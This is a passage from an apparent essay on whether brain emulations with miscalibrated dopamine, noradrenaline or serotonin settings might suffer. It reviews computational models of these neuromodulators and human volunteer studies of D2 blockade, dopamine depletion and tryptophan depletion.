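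They also separate the immediate effects of low dopamine from the learned ones. In one experiment, rats could climb a barrier for four pellets or take a single pellet from an open arm of the maze. Healthy rats usually climbed, but dopamine-depleted rats came to prefer the easy pellet. Niv and colleagues suggest that, with weakened dopamine bursts, the rats learned to value four pellets as two and one as a half, so the difference was too small to justify the climb. If so, a depleted rat should still climb on its first trial, but more slowly. By the same reasoning, a newly started emulation with too little dopamine might at first seem slow but otherwise like its original, and lose interest in demanding goals only as it learned.

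The evidence that dopamine affects vigour is stronger than the evidence that it does so by carrying r̄. *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) tested the theory on healthy people performing two tasks that involved effort, and found that dopamine affected vigour but not through the opportunity cost of time. Whether tonic dopamine stands for average reward or average punishment is also open to dispute. Daw and Dayan, two of the theory's originators, had earlier proposed with Sham Kakade, in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* (2002), that tonic dopamine stands for the average rate of punishment and tonic serotonin for the average rate of reward. Too little dopamine would then signal an unusually safe world. Niv and colleagues think the two views may be compatible, because an animal that can escape a punishment also has reason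 to hurry.

### Wanting and liking

None of these equations separates the motivation to get a reward from the pleasure of having it. The psychologist Kent Berridge calls the first "wanting" and the second "liking", and argues that dopamine mainly drives wanting. His best-known evidence comes from rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the striatum. They no longer sought food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they made the same facial movements as healthy rats when a sweet solution was put on their tongues. The lever-pressing experiments are consistent with his view, since dopamine-depleted rats worked less for their pellets but ate them at the normal speed.

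Facial movements are only an indirect measure of a rat's pleasure. But if Berridge is right, too little dopamine should cause only one half of anhedonia, the loss of interest, and leave pleasure intact. An emulation in this state might enjoy music when someone plays it but never ask for any. It is doubtful that this amounts to suffering. Too much dopamine could be worse, because the emulation might feel driven towards things that give it no pleasure.

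### Noradrenaline as gain

Noradrenaline theories concern how strongly neurons respond to whatever input they receive. Servan-Schreiber, Printz and Cohen, in *The Effect of Catecholamines on Performance*, modelled a neuron's response to an input x as

f(x) = 1/(1 + e^−(Gx + b))

where G is the gain and b is a bias, which they set to −1. (This b has nothing to do with the dopamine offset.) Catecholamines are the chemical family that includes noradrenaline and dopamine, and in the model they raise G. The table gives the response, as a share of the maximum, at normal gain and at gains four times too low and too high.

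| Input | G = 0.25 | G = 1 | G = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (x = 2) | 38% | 73% | 99.9% |
| Weak (x = 0.5) | 29% | 38% | 73% |
| Inhibitory (x = −1) | 22% | 12% | 0.7% |

When gain is too low, a strong input produces the response a weak one normally would, and inputs of different strengths become hard to tell apart. When gain is too high, a weak input produces the response a strong one normally would, so a creak on the stairs would register like a knock at the door.

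Much smaller errors can affect performance. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained a network to watch a series of letters and report whenever two in a row were identical. Raising the gain, G, from 1.0 to 1.1 cut its misses from 13.0% to 6.6%, while false alarms barely changed. In healthy children, the stimulant methylphenidate, which raises both catecholamines, cut misses on a similar test from 11.7% to 5.5%. Higher gain doesn't help a single neuron, because it amplifies signal and noise alike, but in a chain the later neurons add more noise, and a signal that the first neuron has amplified stands out better against it.

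Raising gain improves performance only up to a point. *An Integrative Theory of Locus Coeruleus-Norepinephrine Function* (Aston-Jones and Cohen, 2005) describes an inverted U. Animals are drowsy when the locus coeruleus fires very slowly, and they perform best when it fires at a moderate rate with bursts at important moments. When the background rate is high and the bursts disappear, they become distractible. Aston-Jones and Cohen think this distractible mode helps an animal leave a task that is no longer rewarding and look for something better. An emulation stuck in this mode would keep abandoning what it was doing, whether or not anything better was available.

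Doya's version seems to conflict with this, because more noradrenaline makes the system pick the better option more reliably. For a choice between two options, his formula is the same curve, with x as the difference in value and no bias. If the better option is ahead by 1, the system picks it 56% of the time at G = 0.25, 73% at G = 1 and 98% at G = 4. Both accounts can be right if timing matters. A burst at the moment of decision amplifies the winning option, while constantly high gain also amplifies every distraction. A builder who got the average noradrenaline level right but left out the bursts could therefore still produce a distractible emulation.

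Aston-Jones and Cohen also link extreme arousal to anxiety, but the gain curve alone doesn't explain why this state is unpleasant. According to the review *The locus coeruleus-noradrenergic system*, how strongly a stimulus excites the locus coeruleus doesn't seem to depend on whether it is pleasant or aversive, so high gain might intensify pleasure as readily as fear. High gain seems most likely to cause alarm when there is already something to fear, or when another error has made ordinary events look threatening.

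### Two accounts of serotonin

Lowering serotonin in people who have recovered from depression can bring their symptoms back. This is puzzling because much evidence links serotonin with predicting bad outcomes, which suggests that lowering it should improve mood. To explain this, Dayan and Huys (2008) propose in *Serotonin, Inhibition, and Negative Mood* that serotonin stops an animal, or a train of thought, from continuing towards something bad.

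The model has 800 "thoughts" and 200 outcomes, half of them good and half bad. Each thought leads at random to one of eight other thoughts or outcomes, mostly of the same kind (good or bad). A thought with a positive value always continues. A thought with a negative value V continues with probability e^(αV), where α is the strength of serotonin's effect. A thought with a value of −0.1 continues 14% of the time at α = 20, 61% of the time at α = 5, and always at α = 0.

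The model first learns its values over 20,000 trains of thought with α at 20. Because it rarely follows bad thoughts to the end, the values it learns are too high. Dayan and Huys then lower α without further learning. Trains of thought now continue to bad outcomes, which are much worse than the learned values predict. At α = 0, the average outcome drops from clearly positive to slightly negative. The share of time spent among the good thoughts falls only from 55% to 50%, so most of the harm comes from where the thoughts end. When the model also tends to restart from its worst thoughts, as depressed people tend to recall bad memories, the share falls to 27%.

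This experiment closely resembles an emulation with too little serotonin. The emulation's synapses would come from someone who had learned about the world with normal serotonin, but it would run without the protection that their learning relied on. This mismatch causes the nasty surprises. An emulation that had learned with low serotonin from the start would have more accurate expectations, though it would still need to learn to avoid bad outcomes without the reflex.

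Doya earlier proposed that serotonin sets the discount factor γ, and so controls how patient the system is. A reward of 10 that is 20 steps away is worth about 3.6 now if γ is 0.95, but only about 0.1 if γ is 0.8. Only the system with the higher γ would wait for it rather than take a reward of 1 immediately. Experiments on mice support part of this. Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki (2021) report in *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* that activating serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus made mice wait longer for food. The effect was strongest when food was likely but its timing was uncertain, which a fixed discount factor doesn't explain well. They suggest that serotonin raises the animal's confidence that the reward will come.

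Both accounts predict impulsiveness when serotonin is low, Dayan and Huys's because bad options are no longer inhibited and Doya's because distant consequences count for less. A choice between a small reward now and a larger one later, with no punishment involved, should separate the two. Only Doya's account predicts impulsiveness there, because there is no bad option to inhibit. The waiting experiments come close to this test and favour Doya. A different task favours Dayan and Huys. People were slower to learn or less accurate at pressing a button associated with punishment, even though pressing it correctly couldn't make things worse, and the difference disappeared when their serotonin was lowered.

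The disagreement matters most for dread. If γ falls from 0.95 to 0.8, the discounted value of a punishment of −10 that is 20 steps away shrinks from −3.6 to −0.1. On the discounting account, a lack of serotonin should therefore make people worry less about distant harm. On Dayan and Huys's account, it should expose them to more bad thoughts and worse surprises. Doya and colleagues now hold a broader theory, in which serotonin signals how much time and how many resources are available. An animal short of both should act hastily and respond to threats by freezing or panicking. This prediction is closer to Dayan and Huys's, although Doya and colleagues acknowledge that many observations don't fit their theory.

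A wrong serotonin setting may have several effects. Doya and colleagues describe serotonin neurons that project to the central amygdala, a region involved in fear, and increase anxious behaviour in mice when activated. Other serotonin neurons promote waiting or help animals cope with stress. An emulation with a single serotonin setting couldn't reproduce these differences, and raising that setting to relieve impatience might also increase anxiety.

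### Why blocking dopamine can cause restlessness

Akathisia is hard to explain with the theory of tonic dopamine. Antipsychotic drugs block D2 receptors, so the brain should respond as though dopamine were low, and patients should slow down. *Schizophrenia and disordered sensorimotor control* (Joseph, Adams and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 3,775 patients on these drugs, of whom 15.4% had parkinsonism, a syndrome of slow movement, stiffness and tremor, but 21.2% had akathisia. The survey had no unmedicated group for comparison, but volunteers without schizophrenia can also develop akathisia after a single dose of a dopamine blocker.

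Under the formula τ* = √(C/r̄), a fall in r̄ cannot make anyone restless. *Acute akathisia* (Friedman, 2015) cites a study in which Lars Farde found that a drug that selectively blocks D1 receptors can cause akathisia, as D2 blockers do. This counts against one possible explanation of the restlessness, which is that D2 blockers also block the autoreceptors that restrain dopamine release, so extra dopamine could reach the unblocked D1 receptors and speed people up.

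Another explanation is that dopamine has different effects in different parts of the brain. Losing its effect in the upper striatum might slow movement, while losing it in the frontal cortex or part of the accumbens might cause restlessness. Friedman cites a 1978 study by Tassin and colleagues, which related the hyperactivity of rats with damaged dopamine neurons to the loss of dopamine fibres in the frontal cortex. The study shows that less dopamine can mean more movement, but destroying fibres differs from blocking receptors, and a hyperactive rat may not feel driven to move. The regional explanation is plausible, but no one has yet shown which region is responsible in people.

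A third possibility is that noradrenaline overcompensates for the missing dopamine. Propranolol, which blocks some noradrenaline receptors, is among the best-studied treatments for akathisia. In rats, it reduced the activity that the dopamine blocker haloperidol triggers in certain brain regions. Friedman also cites a case of severe akathisia from atomoxetine, which blocks noradrenaline reuptake. These findings make noradrenaline a plausible contributor, but a treatment can relieve a symptom without acting on its cause. Mirtazapine relieves akathisia even though it increases noradrenaline release. It also blocks serotonin 2A receptors, as do mianserin and cyproheptadine, which researchers have tried against akathisia. Serotonin may therefore matter as much as noradrenaline.

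The regional and noradrenaline explanations fit together fairly well. Aston-Jones and Cohen note that the locus coeruleus doesn't project to the caudate and putamen, which make up the upper striatum. Its noradrenaline couldn't compensate for lost dopamine there, so movement would slow, but it could compensate in other regions, perhaps too strongly. Anton Loonen and Stephen Stahl have proposed something similar within the accumbens, where overactive noradrenaline would create a mismatch between the outer part, or shell, and the core.

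Aston-Jones and Cohen's theory also suggests why such compensation might occur. If blocked dopamine receptors make every activity seem unrewarding, the locus coeruleus should switch to the mode in which the animal gives up its task and looks for another. No other task would seem worthwhile, so the animal would keep searching. That resembles akathisia, in which people can't settle to anything and moving brings only brief relief. This is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why the same drug makes one patient restless and another slow.

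If the conjecture is right, the risk to an emulation depends on which other neuromodulator systems it includes. A model with dopamine but no noradrenaline, like the rat cortex of Colangelo and colleagues, could at most become sluggish from a dopamine error. A more complete emulation with the same error could become restless, because it would also have the noradrenaline system that overreacts.

### From a computed quantity to a feeling

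Dayan and Huys acknowledge that neither depression nor anxiety has a complete definition in terms of reinforcement. A low r̄ could accompany either despair or contented rest. The missing definition matters in practice, as the dopamine offset shows. If a bad mood consists in negative prediction errors, the emulation feels worst at the start and recovers as its expectations fall. If a bad mood consists in low values, the emulation feels nearly normal at first, then gets steadily worse and stays bad. The equations are the same in both cases, so they give no reason to prefer either reading.

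Rewards in these theories also lack a natural zero. If a system has no option to stop, subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change its choices, so its behaviour doesn't reveal the reward level at which its life turns from pleasant to unpleasant. People do seem to have such a point, and they can say when a drug has pushed them below it.

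## Volunteer experiments that blocked or depleted dopamine

Healthy volunteers provide the best evidence on whether weakened dopamine signalling causes distress, because a patient's distress may come from the illness instead. Researchers have weakened volunteers' dopamine signalling in two ways. Antipsychotic drugs such as haloperidol block D2 receptors and so act like a gain error. The drug alpha-methyl-para-tyrosine (AMPT) inhibits the enzyme that turns tyrosine into L-DOPA, so neurons have less dopamine to release, as in a level error. Either method can make a healthy person restless and miserable within a day or so. How often this is reported depends on the drug, the dose, the person and how the researchers ask.

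### Single doses of a D2 blocker

*Immediate Effects of Droperidol* (Healy and Farquhar, 1998) describes the effects of 5 mg of droperidol, a D2 blocker, on 20 people in an experiment on attention in Bangor, Wales. The volunteers were nurses, doctors, psychologists and other university researchers with no history of psychiatric treatment. The team randomly gave each volunteer droperidol, the tranquilliser lorazepam or a placebo, without saying which, and set them tedious computer tests one and three hours later.

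All 20 became restless and wanted to get up and walk out, and the feeling lasted at least until the evening. Fifteen were irritable and belligerent. Nine were quite sure that they were restless but not dysphoric. The other eleven were dysphoric, and one broke down in tears within an hour. Some of them feared that the state would never end, some were disheartened by how much effort simple things now took, and some found their unhappiest memories coming back. Two volunteers had suicidal feelings on the day, and two more had them over the following days. No one on placebo or lorazepam had a bad experience, apart from sedation with lorazepam.

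All 20 recovered fully, seven of them more or less by the next morning. Another five stayed intensely restless through the second day, and three more were restless into the third. The remaining five were unwell for longer, three of them for a week. One of those three got steadily worse until the third day.

The design has weaknesses. The person who supervised the tests knew who had taken what. Much of the detail comes from interviews in the following weeks and from two focus groups, where people may have influenced each other's memories. But the volunteers described these effects before they learned which drug they had taken (except one, who learned early because the effects lasted so long), and the lorazepam and placebo groups took the same dull tests without such reactions.

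Healy and Farquhar compare their results with those of King and colleagues, who in 1995 reported giving 51 volunteers in Northern Ireland a single 5 mg oral dose of haloperidol. King's team ran the study twice, with 26 people and then 25, to measure how the body absorbs and clears the drug. Ten people in each group, about 40%, became dysphoric. They typically began to say about three hours after the dose that they had to get out or go home, and that they would be all right outside. Between 40% and 50% dropped out, mostly because of side effects. The study had no placebo group and used no formal rating scales for side effects.

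In the second group, King's team injected all ten dysphoric volunteers with 10 mg of procyclidine, which blocks some acetylcholine receptors. Seven responded well and two became euphoric, and the dysphoria was gone within two to three hours. The team warned that procyclidine might simply be a stimulant that lifts anyone's mood. Five of the Bangor volunteers took it as 5 mg tablets, and none found it helped much. The injection may have worked better because the dose was larger and acted faster, but without a placebo injection it's hard to say how much of the relief came from the drug.

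### Distress that observers missed

King's two groups took the same drug at the same dose, but the investigator found far more akathisia in the second. He recorded two probable cases and no definite ones in the first group. When he tested the second group, he had heard the same complaints before and was looking for akathisia, and he recorded four probable cases and four definite ones. The paper's abstract gives the rates as 8% and 16%, but the second group's rate would be 32% if the probable and definite cases in the table were different people. The number of dysphoric volunteers was the same in both groups, so the extra cases probably came from closer attention rather than a worse reaction.

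Healy and Farquhar found a wider gap between what volunteers reported during the tests and what they said later. Only two of their 20 volunteers reported discomfort at the time. The other 18 later said they had been acutely restless, impatient or dysphoric even while denying it. Some hadn't wanted to seem fooled by the experiment. Others hoped the feeling would go away if they ignored it, or couldn't believe a small dose of a common drug was responsible. Several left the last session unsure whether they had taken an active drug. About half of the dysphoric volunteers blamed the drug, while the rest knew the drug had set off the mood but thought the experience revealed something about themselves.

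Other people's impressions were no more reliable. The experimenter saw mild physical restlessness in only six of the 20. Some volunteers looked unusually calm and relaxed to the people they lived with but felt they were seething inside. Healy and Farquhar suspect that the drug had slightly stiffened their faces, as in early parkinsonism.

Faulty memory may explain some of the more colourful details in the later accounts, since volunteers could have come to remember an irritating afternoon as an ordeal by the time the focus groups met. It does not explain why all 20 people on droperidol gave such accounts and nobody on placebo did.

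The setting affected how bad the drug felt. Some volunteers found the detachment not unpleasant when they gave up on doing anything and lay in bed, but became distressed when they felt they had to perform. The same weakening of dopamine may therefore be tolerable when a brain is idle but distressing when it is busy, and most plans for emulations involve giving them tasks.

Low doses can do the opposite, changing performance but not mood. Healy and Farquhar cite a 1997 study by Williams and colleagues, who injected volunteers with saline or haloperidol (0.5 or 1 mg). Ratings of mood, tension and shakiness did not differ overall between the drug and saline, but the drug clearly changed results on several psychological tests. Healy and Farquhar point out that the dose was lower than theirs, that an injection may act differently from a drug taken by mouth, and that Williams's team followed people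 for only an hour and a half. They also wonder whether these volunteers, like their own, failed to report what they felt. The short follow-up is probably the more important weakness, since King's volunteers typically began to complain at around three hours.

### A week on a steady dose

A single dose can't show whether the brain adapts to a drug. In *Striatal dopamine D2/D3 receptor regulation of human reward processing and behaviour*, Osugo, Wall and colleagues (2025) gave healthy people in London a drug for seven days and a placebo for another seven, in random order and at least ten days apart. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew which was which. One group of 25 took amisulpride, which blocks D2 receptors and the closely related D3 receptors, at doses rising to 400 mg a day. Another 25 took aripiprazole, rising to 10 mg a day. Aripiprazole is a partial agonist, meaning it occupies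 the same receptors but activates them at about 25% of dopamine's strength.

The table gives the average difference between drug and placebo on three clinical scales. Higher scores are worse on all three. The negative symptom scale, which runs from 0 to 78, measures losses of motivation, pleasure, speech and emotional expression.

| Score | Amisulpride | Aripiprazole |
|---|---|---|
| Negative symptoms | +4.6 (p = 0.015) | +1.2 (p = 0.10) |
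| Akathisia | +1.5 (p < 0.001) | +1.0 (p = 0.002) |
| Parkinsonism | +1.0 (p = 0.003) | +1.2 (p < 0.001) |

Both drugs therefore caused restlessness that was still present after a week. Only amisulpride clearly raised negative symptoms, although the difference between the two drugs on that scale was not significant (p = 0.094).

Osugo and colleagues list impaired pleasure among the effects of amisulpride, but the separate scores give this little support. Neither the anhedonia score (p = 0.35) nor the score for lost motivation (p = 0.18) changed significantly. Scores did rise for showing less emotion and speaking less. These changes may be partly muscular, because people whose negative symptoms increased most also tended to have the most parkinsonism. A volunteer with a stiff face and slow speech can look emotionally flat without feeling that way. On this evidence, a week of moderate D2 blockade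 makes people restless and less expressive but doesn't reliably take away their enjoyment. This fits Berridge's view that pleasure does not depend on dopamine, though under his theory, motivation should have fallen more clearly.

The volunteers also had their brains scanned while they played a game for small sums of money. Amisulpride weakened the response to winning in the caudate (part of the upper striatum). The response fell more in people with more amisulpride in their blood, and in people whose negative symptoms rose more. Aripiprazole had no such effect. Neither drug changed how fast or accurately people played, so a test of task performance would have missed both the restlessness and the weaker response to winning.

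A rough calculation helps to explain how the two drugs differ. Suppose that a drug occupies a share B of the receptors and activates them at a fraction ε of dopamine's strength, and that dopamine occupies a share θ of those left over. The total D2 signal is then

S = (1 − B) × θ + B × ε

In the mouse model of Ejdrup and colleagues, θ is about 0.55 at rest and 0.45 after a second without firing. Osugo and colleagues estimate B at about 60% for amisulpride and 80% for aripiprazole.

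| | D2 signal at rest | After a pause | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Amisulpride (B = 0.6, ε = 0) | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Aripiprazole (B = 0.8, ε = 0.25) | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

Aripiprazole preserves more of the background (tonic) dopamine signal than amisulpride does, but less of the variation around it (the phasic signal). Osugo and colleagues interpret their results similarly, proposing that some tonic signal is enough for normal responses to reward but that normal movement also needs the phasic signal. They acknowledge that researchers have demonstrated this difference between the drugs only in animals. It also only partly explains the akathisia, which was about equally bad on both drugs even though aripiprazole should have flattened the phasic signal more. Still, the result suggests that checking only an emulation's average dopamine signal may not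 be enough, because an emulation could pass that check and respond normally to rewards while still being restless.

### Cutting dopamine production

AMPT leaves the receptors free and reduces the dopamine that reaches them. It also lowers noradrenaline, which neurons make from dopamine, and this is a drawback in a test of dopamine's effects. Verhoeff and colleagues gave six healthy people 4.5 g of AMPT over 25 hours. The main breakdown product of dopamine in their blood fell by 71%, and that of noradrenaline by 53%. The binding of a radioactive tracer to their D2 receptors rose by 18% because less dopamine was competing with it, so dopamine had been occupying at least 15% of the receptors that the tracer could reach. The true share may be well above that, since AMPT doesn't remove all the dopamine.

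*Subjective Experiences During Dopamine Depletion* (de Haan et al., 2005) describes a 21-year-old medical student who followed the same schedule. He was outgoing and had no psychiatric history. After 7 hours, he felt distant from his surroundings, tired and unmotivated, and sights and sounds seemed less sharp. By 20 hours, he was confused and tense and kept feeling an urge to check his watch. At 24 hours, he had inner restlessness and racing thoughts that he couldn't control or remember. At 28 hours, he felt ashamed, frightened, anxious and depressed, and was afraid that this would continue. He also had a tremor and a mask-like face. He then slept for 11 hours and returned to normal in the hours after hour 42.

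This is the closest published account of how a falling dopamine level feels from hour to hour, but it describes one man who knew he was taking a drug. He may also have been unusual. His tracer binding rose by 27%, compared with 18% in Verhoeff's volunteers and 9% in another group of healthy people, although the studies used different tracers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Either the drug removed more of his dopamine or he had more to begin with.

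*The Effects of L-Dihydroxyphenylalanine on Alertness and Mood* (1995) reports another experiment, which tested whether such effects come from the loss of dopamine and noradrenaline or from something else that AMPT does. In it, 41 healthy men took AMPT, L-DOPA (L-dihydroxyphenylalanine), both or neither. AMPT alone made them sleepier, less calm, tenser and angrier, with a trend towards depression. Adding L-DOPA, which bypasses the enzyme that AMPT inhibits, reversed these effects. The loss of the two chemicals was therefore the cause, but because L-DOPA replenishes both, the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

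The average effects on mood are fairly mild. *Behavioral Response to Catecholamine Depletion in Individuals With Schizophrenia and Healthy Volunteers* (Suker, Mihov and colleagues, 2023) compared AMPT with a sham treatment in 15 healthy men and 15 men with schizophrenia. The sham included a sedating antihistamine so that sleepiness wouldn't reveal who had taken AMPT. Depression scores were higher with AMPT in the two groups combined, with a trend towards a stronger effect in the patients. There was no clear effect on anxiety scores. The healthy men developed no negative symptoms, and AMPT did not make either group less willing to squeeze a handgrip harder for more money. The team did not measure how far dopamine had fallen, and with 15 people per group they could easily have missed moderate effects. But a meta-analysis summarised in *Dopamine in the Brain* also found that depleting dopamine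 and noradrenaline did not lower mood in healthy people on average.

Droperidol thus upset healthy people more consistently than AMPT did, which may be partly because it acts faster. AMPT lowers dopamine over a day, while droperidol took effect within about an hour. Healy and Farquhar suggest that abrupt changes in these chemicals may cause dysphoria and akathisia rather than depression. If so, an emulation would be at risk of both, because a wrong parameter takes full effect as soon as the program starts. The two studies also measured different things, and a standard depression scale may miss the impatience and irritability that the Bangor volunteers described.

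Premise 2 says that the change in dopamine causes the distress. These experiments support it most strongly for restlessness, because Osugo and colleagues randomised the order of drug and placebo, and amisulpride acts on little besides D2 and D3 receptors. There is good evidence that a drug caused the dysphoria, but it is less certain that it did so by blocking D2 receptors. Healy and Farquhar raise the possibility that drugs of this type cause akathisia through another target, the sigma receptors. The experiments support the premise only weakly for anhedonia.

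### How much of the D2 signal people can lose

Brain scans can show how much D2 blockade it takes to cause harm. Researchers inject a radioactive tracer that binds to D2 receptors, and measure how much less of it binds when a person is on a drug. The fall gives the drug's receptor occupancy. If dopamine release stays the same, a pure blocker that occupies a share B of the receptors reduces the D2 signal to 1 − B of normal. (Blocking the autoreceptors may in fact raise release, so the real loss could be smaller.)

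In *Relationship Between Dopamine D2 Occupancy, Clinical Response, and Side Effects*, Kapur and colleagues scanned 22 patients with first-episode schizophrenia who were taking low doses of haloperidol. For each of three effects, they found a level of D2 occupancy above which it became significantly more likely.

| Effect | D2 receptors occupied | D2 signal remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Psychotic symptoms improve | 65% | 35% |
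| Prolactin (a hormone that dopamine holds down) rises | 72% | 28% |
| Movement side effects appear | 78% | 22% |

Earlier studies reviewed in *PET technology for drug development in psychiatry* put the first threshold at about 70% and the last at about 80%. The gap between benefit and harm is wider than it looks in terms of occupancy, because going from 65% to 78% cuts the remaining signal by more than a third.

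These thresholds suggest that the tolerable range is wide. An emulation whose D2 receptors responded at half strength would correspond to a person at 50% occupancy, well below the level at which movement side effects become common. One whose receptors responded at a fifth of normal strength would correspond to 80% occupancy, which is above that level. An emulation might therefore tolerate a twofold error in this direction but not a fivefold one. The experiments so far have not tested receptors that respond too strongly.

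Mood seems to suffer at somewhat lower D2 receptor occupancy than movement does. In *Subjective Experience and Striatal Dopamine D2 Receptor Occupancy in Patients With Schizophrenia* (2000), de Haan and colleagues scanned 22 patients on olanzapine or risperidone. Those with higher occupancy reported less self-control and poorer emotional regulation, and had more symptoms of depression, while occupancy was unrelated to movement symptoms. The correlations would not have been statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But *Adverse subjective experience with antipsychotics* (2007) found the same pattern in 12 patients randomly assigned to low or high doses, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose because the sickest patients received the most drug. *Dopamine D2 Receptor Occupancy Estimated From Plasma Concentrations of Four Different Antipsychotics* (Veselinović,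 Scharpenberg and colleagues, 2019) also linked higher occupancy to lower wellbeing, though not separately for each of the newer drugs.

*Relationship between subjective well-being and aripiprazole* (Kim, Ock and colleagues, 2022) reviews this work and puts the best range for patients' wellbeing at 60% to 70% occupancy. The evidence includes a six-week trial in which three patients on haloperidol within that range averaged 211 points on a wellbeing scale, and five above it averaged 141. Patients below 60% may feel worse because the drug is not controlling their psychosis, so the lower limit does not apply to emulations of healthy people.

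Healthy volunteers can react at levels of receptor occupancy that many patients tolerate. Amisulpride made them restless at about 60%. In Lars Farde's scanning study, three of four healthy people became restless when a drug occupied 45% to 59% of their D1 receptors. A D2 blocker made 14 of 20 healthy people and 7 of 13 patients restless, and the restlessness coincided with peak binding. This timing is good evidence that blockade was the cause. It also suggests that restlessness can start soon after a receptor error begins and end soon after it stops, although the week-long reactions in Bangor show that recovery can take longer.

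It isn't clear that healthy people are inherently more sensitive than patients. King and colleagues thought the comparison was unfair, because volunteers usually take one dose and patients have had weeks to get used to the drug. They found that haloperidol's effect on volunteers' eye movements peaked at 4 mg, close to the average dose of 3.7 mg at which patients first show slight movement effects. An emulation of a healthy person would presumably start out like a volunteer on a first dose.

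Occupancy is a poor guide to how much D2 signal remains under aripiprazole. According to *Therapeutic Reference Range for Aripiprazole in Schizophrenia Revised*, the drug needs to occupy more than 90% of D2 receptors to work. At 95% occupancy, the formula above gives a D2 signal of about 0.27, or roughly half of normal, whereas a pure blocker would leave only 5%. Kim and colleagues note that patients who switched to aripiprazole from blockers reported feeling better even though their occupancy was above 80%. But in Kim's own study of eight patients, wellbeing was lower in those with higher occupancy, which suggests that aripiprazole isn't harmless.

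### Differences between people

The same dose affects people very differently, for two reasons. One is that different amounts of the drug reach the brain. In Kapur's study, occupancy ranged from 38% to 87%. Occupancy is C/(C + K), where C is the drug's concentration and K is the concentration at which half the receptors are occupied, so this range implies an elevenfold difference in C/K. The doses differed by at most a factor of five, so other differences between the patients must account for at least a factor of two. Healy and Farquhar suspect that differences in how fast people break down the drug also explain why some of their volunteers were ill for a week.

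The other reason is that people respond differently to the same occupancy. *Drug information update. Unconventional treatment strategies for schizophrenia* cites clinical studies in which only 30% of patients had adverse effects at haloperidol levels predicted to occupy 90% of D2 receptors. The true share may be higher, because much distress goes unreported, but many people could still lose about nine tenths of their D2 signal without obvious harm. Yet half that occupancy at D1 receptors made some healthy volunteers restless.

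Only the second kind of variation carries over to emulations. An emulation has no liver to break down a drug, so a builder who sets the D2 response to a fifth of normal gets exactly that. Whether that is distressing may still depend on whose brain was scanned, so if one emulation seems content with a dopamine setting, that is weak evidence that the same setting is safe for another.

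## Volunteer experiments that altered serotonin or noradrenaline

Weakening dopamine signalling makes many healthy people restless and some of them miserable. Serotonin is the best evidence that not every large change to a neuromodulator has this effect, which matters because otherwise nearly every badly set emulation would be at risk. Researchers have sharply cut serotonin production in hundreds of healthy volunteers, usually for an afternoon, and on average their mood has barely changed. Raising serotonin or noradrenaline has more varied effects, from calm to panic.

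### How tryptophan depletion works

The brain makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid that people can get only from food. *Effects of tryptophan depletion on anxiety, a systematic review* (Schopman, Bosman and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard way to deplete tryptophan. Volunteers eat little of it for a day, fast overnight, and then drink about 100 g of mixed amino acids that include no tryptophan. The body uses up tryptophan from the blood as it builds proteins from the mixture. Within five to seven hours, blood tryptophan falls by about 80%.

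The remaining tryptophan also faces more competition to enter the brain, because it shares a transporter with five other large amino acids, and the drink is full of them. The amount that gets through is roughly proportional to T/L, where T is the concentration of tryptophan in the blood and L is the combined concentration of its competitors. If T falls to a fifth of normal and L doubles, about a tenth as much gets through. This agrees with *A Comprehensive Review of Nutritional Influences on the Serotonergic System* (2025), which puts the fall in serotonin production at up to 90%. For comparison, volunteers take a sham drink that contains tryptophan.

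Depletion is a level error, but nobody knows how large the error is in the fluid around the receptors. Neurons store serotonin, and their autoreceptors may let them release a larger share of it when it runs low. Jauhar, Cowen and Browning (2023) note in *Fifty years on* that brain scans have not shown a change in serotonin receptors or transporters after depletion, though the tracers may respond poorly to serotonin. Moncrieff and colleagues (2022), in *The serotonin theory of depression*, question whether the method reliably lowers brain serotonin and add that the drink may have other effects, for instance on the brain's blood vessels.

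### Mood after depletion

Ruhé and colleagues (2007) pooled 45 tryptophan depletion studies in *Mood is indirectly related to serotonin, norepinephrine and dopamine levels in humans*. The table shows their results for studies in which each person took the depletion drink and the sham drink on different days. An effect of −1 means mood was one standard deviation lower after depletion than after the sham.

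| People | Effect on mood (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Healthy, no family history of depression | −0.19 (−0.43 to 0.05) |
| Healthy, with a family history | −0.56 (−1.00 to −0.13) |
| Recovered from depression, on antidepressants | −0.49 (−0.89 to −0.10) |
| Recovered from depression, unmedicated | −1.90 (−3.02 to −0.78) |

The first effect is small and could be zero. The last estimate is large but uncertain, because *A leaky umbrella has little value* (2023), a reply to Moncrieff and colleagues, says that several of the studies behind it came from one research group and that removing a possible outlier reduces it to −1.06.

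An average can also hide a split between people who react and people who don't. Booij, Van der Does and colleagues (2002) report in *Predictors of Mood Response to Acute Tryptophan Depletion* that depressive symptoms appear after depletion in 50% to 60% of recovered patients who take a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), the most common type of antidepressant. These patients may be vulnerable partly because an SSRI works by keeping released serotonin outside the cell for longer, which has little effect if the cell has hardly any to release.

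The vulnerability seems to be specific to serotonin. Ruhé and colleagues also pooled studies of a drink without phenylalanine and tyrosine, which the brain uses to make dopamine and noradrenaline. The drink did not lower mood in people who had recovered from depression.

Later experiments have mostly found the same in healthy people. Moncrieff and colleagues list the ten most recent depletion studies at the time of their review. Eight tested healthy volunteers, between 15 and 85 at a time, and none of those found an effect on mood. The only study that found an effect tested 64 people in remission from depression who also had a family history of it, but the difference arose mainly because their scores improved after the sham drink.

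Older reviews are less consistent. One that Moncrieff and colleagues cite found no effect on mood in 17 of 19 studies of healthy people, whereas *L-Tryptophan*, a review of research on the amino acid, reports no effect in about half of studies. Some of the earliest experiments found modestly lower mood in healthy young men, and several later ones suggest that women react more. So a few healthy people probably feel worse, but nothing in this literature resembles the droperidol experiment in Bangor.

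Jauhar and colleagues conclude that low serotonin is neither necessary nor sufficient for depression, but that it can trigger a relapse in people who have been depressed before. They disagree with Moncrieff and colleagues about what this implies for the causes of depression. That dispute hardly affects the case of emulations, because both sides accept that lowering serotonin has little effect on healthy volunteers.

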